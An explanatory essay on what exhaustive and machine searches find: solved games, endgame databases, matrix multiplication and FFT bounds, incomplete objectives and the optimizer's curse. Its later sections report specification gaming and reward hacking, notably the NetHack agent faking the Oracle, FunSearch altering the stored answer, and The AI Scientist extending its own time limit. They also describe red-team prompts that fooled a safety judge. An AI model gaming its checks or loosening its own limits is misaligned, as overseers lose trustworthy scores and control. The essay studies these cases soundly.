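### Connect Four and checkers

Scherer's examples of a "sufficiently compact" universe were Connect Four and checkers, and computers have solved both by exhaustion.

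In Connect Four, two players drop discs into a board of seven columns and six rows, and the first to line up four wins. James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved the game in 1988, 15 days apart. Böck (2025) went further in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, building a table with the result of each of the roughly 4.5 trillion positions that can arise.

Böck's program first works forwards, finding every position possible after one disc, two discs, and so on up to 42. It then works backwards from the full boards. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. If there is no such move but at least one leads to a draw, the position is drawn. Otherwise it is lost. The program applies these rules to large sets of positions at once, each set stored as a logical formula. The program ran for 47 hours on one processor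 core, and the table takes up 89.6 gigabytes.

The first player can win by starting in the centre column. Against the best defence, though, the winning disc is the 41st of a possible 42. Starting in a column next to the centre allows the opponent to draw, and starting any further out loses.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many for a complete table. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three levels of solving a game. At the lowest level, researchers have proved the result of perfect play but have not found a strategy that achieves it. A weak solution adds such a strategy from the starting position. A strong solution, like Böck's, covers every position. Schaeffer and colleagues solved checkers weakly, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

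The team that solved checkers worked from both ends of the game. One program calculated the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Another searched forwards from the start until it reached those positions, which it did fairly soon because players must capture whenever they can. The project began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak. The tables of results for positions with up to eight pieces first took seven years to compute. In 2001, faster computers allowed the team to redo them in a month.

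The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, or one in five million of all possible positions. It could skip the rest because a strategy for Black needs only one good move in each position, although it has to answer every reply by White. The program often didn't need exact results. After one of Black's opening moves, White has seven replies. The program proved that one of them leads to a draw and that Black gets at least a draw after the other six. It didn't need to determine whether Black could win after any of those six, because White can choose the reply that draws.

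Human knowledge helped find the proof but is not part of it. The team gave the program a line of good play from the checkers literature as a starting point. The program also used estimates from Chinook, the team's checkers-playing program, to decide where to search. At first it treated any position with a fairly high estimate as won, then gradually raised the threshold until only proven wins counted, so a bad estimate could waste time but not make the result wrong.

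Grandmasters had believed for decades that checkers is a draw, so nobody was surprised when a search of 10^14 positions proved it. Schaeffer and colleagues also compared the main lines of play with published human analysis and found only unimportant errors in the analysis.

### Working backwards from checkmate

Chess is too large to solve from the start, but computers have solved its endings with few pieces. The method resembles Böck's second step. For two kings and three other pieces, a program lists every way of placing them on the board. If rotated and mirrored boards count as the same, two kings can stand in 462 different ways, so there are at most 462 × 64³, or about 121 million, positions for each side to move. To find White's wins, the program then proceeds as follows:

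1. It marks every position in which Black is checkmated.
2. It marks every position in which White can move to one of those. White mates in one from here.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to positions marked in step 2.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, counting one more move each time, until it finds nothing new to mark.

White can't force a win from any position that is still unmarked. A capture leads to an ending with fewer pieces, so the program has to solve those endings first. It never estimates who stands better.

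The ending of two bishops against a knight shows how far such a database can differ from expert opinion. Neither side has pawns, so to win, White must either capture the knight or checkmate with it still on the board. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for Black, who puts the knight one square diagonally in from a corner and keeps the king beside it. The bishops seemed unable to break up this arrangement, so for more than a century chess players generally considered the ending a draw if Black could set it up.

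In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Labs calculated the whole ending. White nearly always wins unless Black can win a bishop or otherwise escape at once. In the hardest cases White needs 66 moves to capture the knight or give checkmate. White can force Black out of the Kling and Horwitz position, but Black's king and knight then head for another corner to set it up again, and White must play very precisely to prevent that.

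The old analysts were right that the bishops could not win quickly, but their mistake was probably to conclude that the bishops could not win at all, which the analysts had no way to check by hand. Stopping an analysis when nothing seems to be happening is usually sensible, but here it led them to miss a win.

The win also conflicted with the rules of chess, which let a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If a win takes 66 such moves, a defender who plays perfectly can claim a draw in a tournament before losing. In the 1980s FIDE, the international chess federation, allowed extra moves in several such endings, but it returned to a single limit of 50 in 1992.

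Larger databases contain much longer wins. In the early 1990s Lewis Stiller found that a rook and knight sometimes need 243 moves to force a decisive capture against two knights. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves and thought that a grandmaster would understand them no better than a beginner. In 2012 researchers at Moscow State University completed databases for all endings with seven pieces, including the kings. The longest forced mate is 549 moves, in an ending of queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. In 2022 Marc Bourzutschky reported an eight-piece position in which the win takes at least 584 moves.

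### Poker within a thousandth of a bet

Because the cards are hidden, a perfect poker strategy has to mix its actions in the right proportions, as Libratus did with its bluffs, rather than always make the same move in a given situation. The players' strategies form an equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing only their own. In two-player poker, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and alternates seats will at least break even on average against any opponent.

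In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published a nearly perfect strategy for two-player limit Texas Hold'em, in which the size of every bet is fixed. A program called Cepheus learned it by playing against itself on 4,800 processor cores for 68 days. The researchers then calculated that an opponent who knew the whole strategy and always chose the best reply could win slightly under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand.

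That calculation proves that the strategy is very close to an equilibrium, though not exactly at one. A person who played 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day would play about 61 million hands in 70 years. Results vary by about five big blinds from hand to hand, so the average over those 61 million hands would still be uncertain by more than half a thousandth of a big blind, and the perfect opponent could hardly be sure of having an advantage.

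An equilibrium strategy protects a player from losing but does not necessarily win as much as possible. For example, a player who bluffs constantly would earn more than Cepheus does against someone who folds too often.

### The shortest program for the sign of a number

Massalin also found the four-instruction sign program by exhaustive search. It uses the carry flag and two registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor. At the start, d0 holds the number and d1 can hold any value. The table shows how the four instructions run on the inputs 5, −5 and 0.

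| Instruction | What it does | Input 5 | Input −5 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add.l d0,d0 | Doubles d0 and moves its sign bit into the carry | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
| subx.l d1,d1 | Subtracts d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
| negx.l d0 | Replaces d0 by 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 |
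| addx.l d1,d1 | Doubles d1 and adds the carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 |

After three instructions, d1 is 0 for both 5 and 0. The last instruction still gives different results for them because it also adds the carry. The 9 in the middle column is an unneeded by-product.

The search had already ruled out every shorter program in the search space because each gave at least one wrong output. Massalin also made the search skip any sequence that a shorter one could replace, such as two identical copying instructions in a row. This saves time without weakening the proof, because the shortest program can't contain such a sequence.

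The winning program must also be shown to be correct. Massalin tested the sign programs on −1000, 0 and 456, and then on every whole number from −1024 to 1024, but a 32-bit register can hold about 4.3 billion different numbers. If the third instruction were an ordinary negation, which ignores the carry, the program would pass all of those tests but return −2 for −2,147,483,648, the lowest number the register can hold. Doubling that number pushes its only 1 bit into the carry and leaves 0 in d0. Ordinary negation of 0 then clears the carry, so the last instruction has nothing to add to −2. The published program avoids this error because its third instruction also subtracts the carry.

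An early version of the search checked each program completely by comparing logical formulas, but it tested only 40 programs a second and could search only programs of up to three instructions. The version with quick tests checked 50,000 a second. Massalin inspected its results by hand and had not yet found a wrong one.

The four-instruction program is the shortest for one family of Motorola processors, but three instructions are enough on Intel's 8086, because a single instruction can fill a second register with copies of the sign bit. The shortest program also depends on which instructions the search may use. When Massalin's search could not use jumps, it returned a five-instruction program for the absolute value of a number, while the usual method with a jump takes three. A later superoptimizer from the GNU free-software project leaves most constants out of its search, so it can't guarantee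 the best sequence for every task. Its practical limit is about five instructions, and its longest result, with seven, took several weeks.

Joining the shortest programs for each part of a task doesn't guarantee the shortest program for the whole task. Massalin's longest program, which converts eight decimal digits to binary, combines the results of three separate searches. Nobody had shown that a shorter program for the complete task was impossible.

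### Matrix multiplication

Exhaustive search can't show how fast the best method is for inputs of every size, because there are infinitely many sizes. Proving that a method is the fastest for every size requires a lower bound on the time any method must take.

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and the ordinary way of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The same method works on larger matrices by splitting each matrix into four blocks, and those blocks into four again, and so on. Doubling n then multiplies the work by seven, so the total grows as n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication, written ω, is the lowest power that any method can approach.

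The product has n² entries, so ω can't be below 2. Many researchers thought it was exactly 2, which would mean that doubling n multiplies the work by only about four. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) traced opinions about this to "a sense of how the world should be". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2, but he was sceptical because he knew of no strong argument either way (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026). After decades of work, the best methods had reached only about 2.371.

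In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the matrix multiplication exponent ω is at most 9/4. The proof showed that suitable methods exist but did not construct one. Explicit constructions followed in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026).

Pass's method begins with polynomials, expressions such as 3 + 2z + z². Suppose a program has to multiply one polynomial A by each of c + 1 others, P₁ to P₍c₊₁₎. It first combines neighbouring ones into c new polynomials

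Eⱼ = Pⱼ − zPⱼ₊₁.

It multiplies each of these by A, shifts the results and adds them. Nearly everything cancels:

AE₁ + zAE₂ + … + zᶜ⁻¹AE꜀ = AP₁ − zᶜAP₍c₊₁₎.

If c is large enough, the two remaining terms don't overlap. The program can read off AP₁ and use it to recover the other products one after another. So far this saves nothing, because the combined polynomials are longer than the original ones. But the method also fits the middle part of one further product into the gap of zeros between the two terms. With c multiplications, the program gets c + 2 results.

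For suitable lengths, the number of results grows by a factor of 1 + 2/c, while the polynomials become longer by a factor of 1 + 3/c. Pass repeats the trick in many variables and turns it into a recipe for blocks like Strassen's. For any chosen c, the exponent can come as close as one likes to

(3/2) · log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, already below the old record. With c = 100 it is 2.261, and as c grows it approaches 3/2 × 3/2 = 9/4.

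Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026), in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, proved that no combination of these ingredients can get below 9/4. Their proof covered only this approach and left open whether a quite different method might do better. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can get below 9/4.

According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), the result covers every method built from additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions. Any such method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions aren't counted. The proof is by contradiction. If some method had an exponent below 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could be used to compress a certain kind of network, which checks whether all the words in a list are different. The compressed network could be compressed again, and enough rounds would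 exceed the limit that a separate theorem places on how far these networks can be compressed.

The proof checker Lean has confirmed that the exponent is 9/4. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge*, Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch, and it passed two different checking programs.

Aaronson was surprised by the value of ω, but more surprised that an AI could prove any lower bound above 2. He had expected this to be nearly as hard as proving P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding them. Finding a fast method takes one idea that works, but proving a lower bound requires ruling out every possible faster method.

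The people who expected an exponent of 2 were right about some rectangular matrices. Amanov and colleagues show that an n²-by-n matrix can be multiplied by an n-by-n² one in only slightly more than n⁴ operations, which is close to the minimum because the answer has n⁴ entries. Square matrices require unavoidable extra work that grows as n^(1/4).

### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform converts N samples of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of N frequencies. Since 1965 programmers have used the fast Fourier transform, or FFT, which needs about N log N operations. Researchers long wondered whether the factor of log N was necessary, and the answer depends on which operations are allowed.

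In the standard theoretical model, called a linear circuit, every step takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about N log N steps are necessary if no constant is larger than 1 in absolute value.

Morgenstern's argument is short and uses the determinant, which measures how much a linear calculation stretches volume. Under his restriction, each step can at most double the largest determinant available. The determinant of the Fourier transform has size N^(N/2), so the number of steps must be at least

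log₂ N^(N/2) = (N/2) log₂ N.

For eight samples this gives a minimum of 12 steps, while the FFT takes 24. The FFT is therefore within a factor of two of the optimum, and the proof didn't require examining any other method. Without the restriction on constants, a step can increase the determinant by any amount, so the argument fails.

Without that restriction, the FFT is not optimal. OpenAI's first improvement, in October 2026, lowered the power of log N from 1 to something like 0.9999999999999. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) called it faster "in some VERY theoretical sense". The November result established that the best possible circuit has about N√(log N) steps, apart from arbitrarily small extra powers of log N (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Lean has checked both the method and the lower bound.

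The square root comes from a related transform that uses only the numbers +1 and −1. For N samples, this transform is a product of log₂ N simpler operations. If a program processes many signals together with suitably shifted signs, a polynomial gives almost all the results exactly, and its degree grows only as the square root of the number of operations. The places where the polynomial fails are known in advance, and the program corrects those results separately.

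For a million samples, log₂ N is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5. Even a perfect implementation could therefore be at most four or five times as fast as the FFT, ignoring the constant factors hidden in the formula. The model also does not count the work of moving data or handling very large or delicate constants, both of which matter on a real computer.

### Why the best answer can look strange

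People prefer solutions that follow a rule, since one rule covers many cases and is easy to teach, but an optimal solution only has to work in its own case. Massalin asked for the shortest program to convert two decimal digits to binary when the computer stores each digit in four bits. The obvious way is to multiply the first digit by ten and add the second. If the digits are H and L, the computer's stored value is 16H + L, and the shortest program subtracts 6H from it to get 10H + L. For 47, the stored value is 16 × 4 + 7 = 71, and 71 − 24 = 47. The program relies on an incidental detail of how the digits are stored, and a programmer who thinks in tens is unlikely to start there.

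The optimal choice may also leave no margin for error. A chess database is calculated on the assumption that neither player makes mistakes, so it ranks a fast win above a slow one even if the fast win requires finding the only correct move ten times in a row. A player who finds such moves 95% of the time would find all ten only about 60% of the time, so the slower win may be the better choice for that player.

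The best moves also don't have to look like progress. People who can't calculate to the end judge a plan by intermediate signs, such as captured pieces or a king driven to the edge. A database already contains the end result, so a program using it can choose moves that make every visible sign worse. If the database stores only wins, draws and losses, the program may make no progress at all, because it could keep choosing winning moves that lead round in a circle. Connect Four always ends, because the board fills up, but even there Böck added a second search that looks for the fastest win.

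Often several answers are equally good. In a drawn checkers position, a move that nearly loses is as good as a safe one if both lead to a draw. A program may choose between them arbitrarily, such as by their order in a list, in which case there is no deeper reason for the choice. In a lost position every move loses, so a perfect player can make moves that look absurd.

Changing the objective can change which move is best. Some chess databases count the moves to checkmate and others count the moves to the next capture or pawn move, so the best move in the same position can differ between two perfect databases. Adding the 50-move rule can turn a win into a draw. Schaeffer and colleagues' checkers strategy never loses, but if the opponent blunders, the proof may not contain the winning reply, because proving a draw didn't require it. Their program, Chinook, might beat a weak player more often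 by setting traps.

The 9/4 result is equally specific. It describes how the work grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, but doesn't establish which method is best for any particular size. Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024) noted that even three-by-three matrices were not fully solved. The best known method then used 23 multiplications, and the proven lower bound was 19. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the new lower bound is about 2.8 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the ordinary method. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic" because the constants hidden in its running time are enormous. For matrices of that size, a method that is provably slower on arbitrarily large matrices would be much faster today.

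## When the written objective leaves out what designers took for granted

A proof that a solution is optimal covers only the written objective and constraints. Designers have other requirements that they never write down, because no colleague would think of breaking them. A search has no access to those requirements, so it can return a solution that everyone in the field would reject immediately.

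### A twenty-hour working day

Suppose a delivery firm has to divide 20 hours of driving a day between two drivers. Ann delivers 10 parcels an hour and Ben delivers 11. If Ann drives for x hours and Ben for y hours, the firm wants to maximise

10x + 11y, subject to x + y ≤ 20, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0.

The best solution is x = 0 and y = 20, which sends Ann home, has Ben drive for 20 hours, and delivers 220 parcels. No human dispatcher would do this, so nobody thought to forbid it. Adding the constraint y ≤ 10 changes the best solution to x = 10 and y = 10, which delivers 210 parcels. Compared with this, the first solution doubles Ben's working day to deliver less than 5% more parcels.

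The answer is extreme because every hour moved from Ann to Ben adds one parcel, so moving more hours keeps raising the total until a limit is reached. If Ann were slightly faster than Ben, the answer would instead give her 20 hours.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system that optimises it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In the example, the missing variable is Ben's rest, which falls from 14 hours a day to four. This doesn't happen to every missing variable, because changing one doesn't always improve the score. The firm's objective also leaves out the colour of the vans, but repainting them wouldn't deliver any more parcels.

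Engineers can also use an incomplete objective for years without trouble, then get a bizarre result after changing something else. If each van holds only 100 parcels a day, Ben stops after about nine hours, and the missing limit on working hours makes no difference until the firm buys bigger vans.

### When a partial objective does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when pursuing an incomplete objective must lead to a bad outcome. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the L attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

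Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute the objective includes.

This may be harmless if the minimum is tolerable. The second theorem guarantees harm under two conditions:

- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This tends to be true when each attribute matters less to the person the more of it there already is.
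- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

Under the first condition, if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the machine will eventually reduce the person's well-being below any given level, however low. This holds no matter which attributes the objective mentions or which search method the machine uses.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and they simply add the four together. The squares of the four values can total at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose to put only revenue and engagement into the objective. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being,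 and no value can fall below zero:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Written objective | Total value to the designers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early part of the run brings real improvement. The score on the written objective keeps rising after that, so designers who watch only it won't notice when the run begins to do harm.

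Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to have the machine hold every unmentioned attribute constant. Any gain in the score can then be a real gain, but somebody has to make sure the machine leaves a long and partly unknown list of things alone. The second is to keep revising the objective so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most. In the example, the designers would stop at 5 for each attribute, where no trade between them helps any more. Revising the objective works only if the machine doesn't waste resources. If it might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

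The theorems assume a machine that can affect everything the person cares about and never stops optimising. Most searches can affect much less. NASA's antenna program could bend a wire into a bad shape, but it could not harm anything else. The summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS, 2020) also raises a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. The model is more useful for explaining which way an incomplete objective pushes a search than for predicting how much damage it will do.

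### The coils that engineers left alone

A tokamak is a ring-shaped fusion reactor that uses magnetic coils to hold a plasma, a very hot gas of charged particles. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne had spent years refining the controllers that adjust these coils. DeepMind researchers worked with them to train a neural network to adjust the coils, using reinforcement learning. Dharna and colleagues quote a 2023 interview in which Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's lead researchers, described what happened.

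The first successful controller kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists hadn't thought possible. But it used coils intended for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the reactor. A human engineer would have known this and not used those coils. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new, but asked the team not to use it again because they feared it would eventually break the machine.

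The team removed those coils from the actions available to the controller and retrained it. The new controller also kept the plasma stable, but without the strain, so the coils had not been necessary. The first controller used them because they helped and its reward did not penalize using them.

The team could instead have subtracted a penalty for strain from the reward. This might have allowed gentle use of the coils, but they would have had to measure the strain and decide how much to accept for a stable plasma. Removing the coils was simpler and safer, though it ruled out any harmless use of them.

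Lehman and colleagues describe a similar omission in optical design. An evolutionary search found a design twice as good as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met all the formal specifications, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

Both scores were accurate, because the coils steadied the plasma and the lens design satisfied its specifications. But the written objectives left out knowledge that designers apply out of habit, such as which coils to leave alone and roughly how big a lens can be.

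### Exploited simulators and a hallucinated Oracle

In other cases the score itself is wrong. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They also differed greatly from one another, which was another reason to doubt them.

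Lehman and colleagues explain that the simulator could not store very large numbers. It rolled over to zero, like a four-digit counter that shows 0000 after 9999. The evolved software braked so violently that the simulator sometimes calculated a force of zero and gave the software a perfect score for putting no stress on the aircraft or its pilot.

Fixing one error may only expose the next. Lehman and colleagues also recount a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms that put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to prevent this, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

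In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back. This is so difficult that researchers usually train programs on easier goals, such as the game's score. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters for points instead of going deeper. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how this can happen. If an objective gives even a small reward for a step towards the goal, the policy with the highest average reward may stay at that step forever.

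Another easier goal is to reach a character called the Oracle, somewhere between the fourth and ninth levels. In 2024 Martin Klissarov and colleagues rewarded an agent for exploring, using a language model's judgements of what looked like progress. The agent succeeded in 40% of its attempts at a task where earlier methods had often failed.

When the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it never left the first level. It hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate it, which causes hallucinations in the game. A hallucinating player sees every monster change into a different one at each step, so a nearby monster often looked like the Oracle at some point. The program that checked for success used only what was on the screen, so it counted this as reaching the Oracle.

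A rare coincidence becomes more likely the longer the agent can wait for it. If the game chose among 400 appearances at random at each step, an agent standing beside one monster would have a 40% chance of seeing it appear as the Oracle within about 200 steps.

Earlier programs had not found this loophole. Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their program found it because the language model's guidance made it better at exploring. If so, the flaw in the success check went unnoticed until a search was capable enough to find it.

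Searches that write programs have even more ways to get a false score. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch once found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed the answer to make the task easier. Another system, The AI Scientist, reached a two-hour limit on its experiments and edited its own code to extend the limit to four hours. These are anecdotes, so they can't show how often this happens.

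### The optimizer's curse

Even an evaluator with no loopholes can mislead if its scores contain random errors. The top candidate usually wins partly because it is good and partly because its error was large and favourable. Its score is therefore too high on average, even if scores across all candidates are not. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

*Optimizer's curse* quotes a simple example in which three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks the option with the highest estimate will, on average, get 0.85 less than estimated.

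The gap between the winner's score and its true quality grows as the search widens. Suppose the true quality of designs follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the evaluator adds a random error with the same spread. On average, half of the winner's score then reflects true quality and half is error. The last column adds a separate danger, a bug in the evaluator that one candidate in 100,000 triggers.

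| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality | Chance that at least one candidate triggers the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 5.44 | 2.72 | 10% |
| 1 million | 6.87 | 3.44 | over 99.9% |

If random error is the only problem, a wider search still finds better designs, although their scores are increasingly exaggerated. But if a scoring bug gives a worthless design a score of 100, a search through 1,000 candidates will probably return a good design, while a search through a million will almost certainly return a worthless one. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) describes the same pattern in systems that generate many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grows, the score keeps rising, but true quality peaks and then falls.

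The same paper gives examples from auctions, where the winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value the most. In classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the winning bid averaged $10.01. Groups of three or four bidders made some profit, while groups of six or seven lost money.

The expected disappointment from the optimizer's curse shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, which corrected some of their original figures. If the true quality of the designs in the table varied three times as much, the winner among 10,000 would be overrated by about 1.2 instead of 2.7.

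One remedy is to move every score towards the average before comparing candidates. If true quality has a variance of τ² around zero and the error has a variance of σ², the best estimate of a candidate's quality is

score × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

When every score is equally noisy, this adjustment makes expectations more realistic without changing which design wins. When some scores are noisier than others, it can change the winner. With τ² = 1, a design that scores 5 on a test with an error variance of 1 has an expected quality of 2.5. A design that scores 4 on a more careful test, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected quality of 3.2 and is the better choice.

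*The optimizer's curse* (2026) notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and a similar one from the following year both used Bayesian methods of this kind. *Valuing Winners* (2026) adds that the best correction depends on the aim, because estimating the winner's value and choosing the winner are different problems.

The effect can account for an entire apparent improvement. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 runs of a program that searches for better instructions for a language model, whose task was to recognise toxic comments in several languages. Each run kept between 5 and 17 candidates. On the test data, the best of these seemed to be 0.021 more accurate, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the one the program had returned. When the researchers picked the best candidate on one half of the data and measured it on the other half, the advantage became −0.001.

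### Telling a discovery from an error

Fresh data, like C-Path's second group of patients, can show that a candidate scored well by luck, but not that the evaluator has a bug, because the same evaluator will repeat its mistake on the new data. A second evaluator is useful only if its errors have different causes. If two evaluators each wrongly accept one candidate in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will wrongly accept the same candidate only one time in a million.

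Dharna and colleagues describe a search for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, in which a second model judged whether each answer was unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that they confused both models, so the models' errors were not independent. The judge began to label safe answers as unsafe, and the search's collection filled up with prompts that didn't work. A judge that compared answers with each other was harder to fool.

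The obvious way to check a result found in a simulator is to try it in the real setting. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play the video game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. In early experiments, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting fireballs, but it did not work in the real game.

A physical trial can also mislead if it always takes place under the same conditions. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported an attempt to evolve a circuit that produces a steady wave of 25,000 cycles per second. They had deliberately left out capacitors, the components that usually set the rhythm. One circuit got a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. It had become a radio receiver, amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory. The evaluator sampled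 only two milliseconds of output, about 50 cycles, and the signal looked stable enough over that time. A longer test in a different room would probably have exposed the problem.

Mathematical results allow a stricter check. FunSearch's cap set contains 512 cards, which form 130,816 pairs. For each pair, exactly one other card would complete a set, so anyone can confirm the result by checking that this card is missing. This check works regardless of how FunSearch found the collection or whether its evaluator had bugs. But a proof can't reveal a missing requirement. If the objective doesn't limit driving time, it is easy to prove that 220 parcels is the maximum, even though that requires Ben to drive for 20 hours.

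Finding missing requirements takes people who know the field, but their first reaction is not always reliable. Experts called an opening move by the checkers program Chinook ugly, but it held up against the world champion. It helps to ask the expert exactly what would go wrong. The fusion physicists could say that the coils would strain the machine, so the team knew what to change before training again. If nobody can name a likely harm, the objection may only reflect habit, and a cautious trial is a reasonable next step.

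Sometimes the unwritten assumption is false. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for complex forms of entanglement, a quantum link between particles, by assembling virtual experiments from the optical parts in his laboratory. He allowed the program two crystals, each of which could produce a pair of photons linked in three possible ways, and assumed that the two pairs together could be linked in at most 3 × 3 = 9 ways. A week later the program had found an arrangement with ten.

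This looked like a bug, but Krenn and his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, worked out the explanation after a few days of discussion. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and quantum mechanics allowed both possibilities to exist together. The photons' origin became one more property that could be entangled. The physicist Leonard Mandel had used a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know about it, and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. Once Krenn and his colleagues understood the idea, they could apply it to other cases by hand. Several groups have since observed some of the predicted effects in the laboratory.

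## Why people who built a search are still surprised by it

Krenn had written every rule his program followed, yet he needed several days to understand its result. Someone who knows an algorithm knows how each step follows from the one before, but the output comes after millions or billions of steps, and usually the only way to find out what it will be is to carry them out.

Deep Blue's programmers could in principle have worked out any of its moves with pencil and paper. But it examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person checking one position a second would have needed more than 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes of its search.

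The builders may also lack information that the result depends on. Many searches make random choices, so two runs of the same code can end differently. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 cards in only four of its 140 runs. Thompson's circuit depended on properties of the chip that nobody had measured.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict the friend's turns, but he can be confident that they will reach the airport as long as he knows that the friend wants to get there, knows the city and drives well enough.

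His main example is chess. Suppose a weak player tries to guess Kasparov's next move, and then the move an ordinary grandmaster would make in the same position. Both guesses will be the same, because each is the best move the weak player can find. The weak player's belief that Kasparov is stronger changes only who they expect to win.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives a reason why nobody can predict all the moves of a much stronger player. Anyone who knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move without a machine's help. The principle is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a person with superhuman intelligence. An editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

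The argument is sound, but it only rules out predicting every move. A weaker player might still predict nine moves in ten and lose because of the tenth. The argument also doesn't imply that the unpredicted moves will look strange.

The predictable outcome of a machine search is a high score on the written objective. The team that trained the fusion controller rewarded it for keeping the plasma stable, so they had some reason to hope it would do that, but no such reason to expect it to spare the coils.

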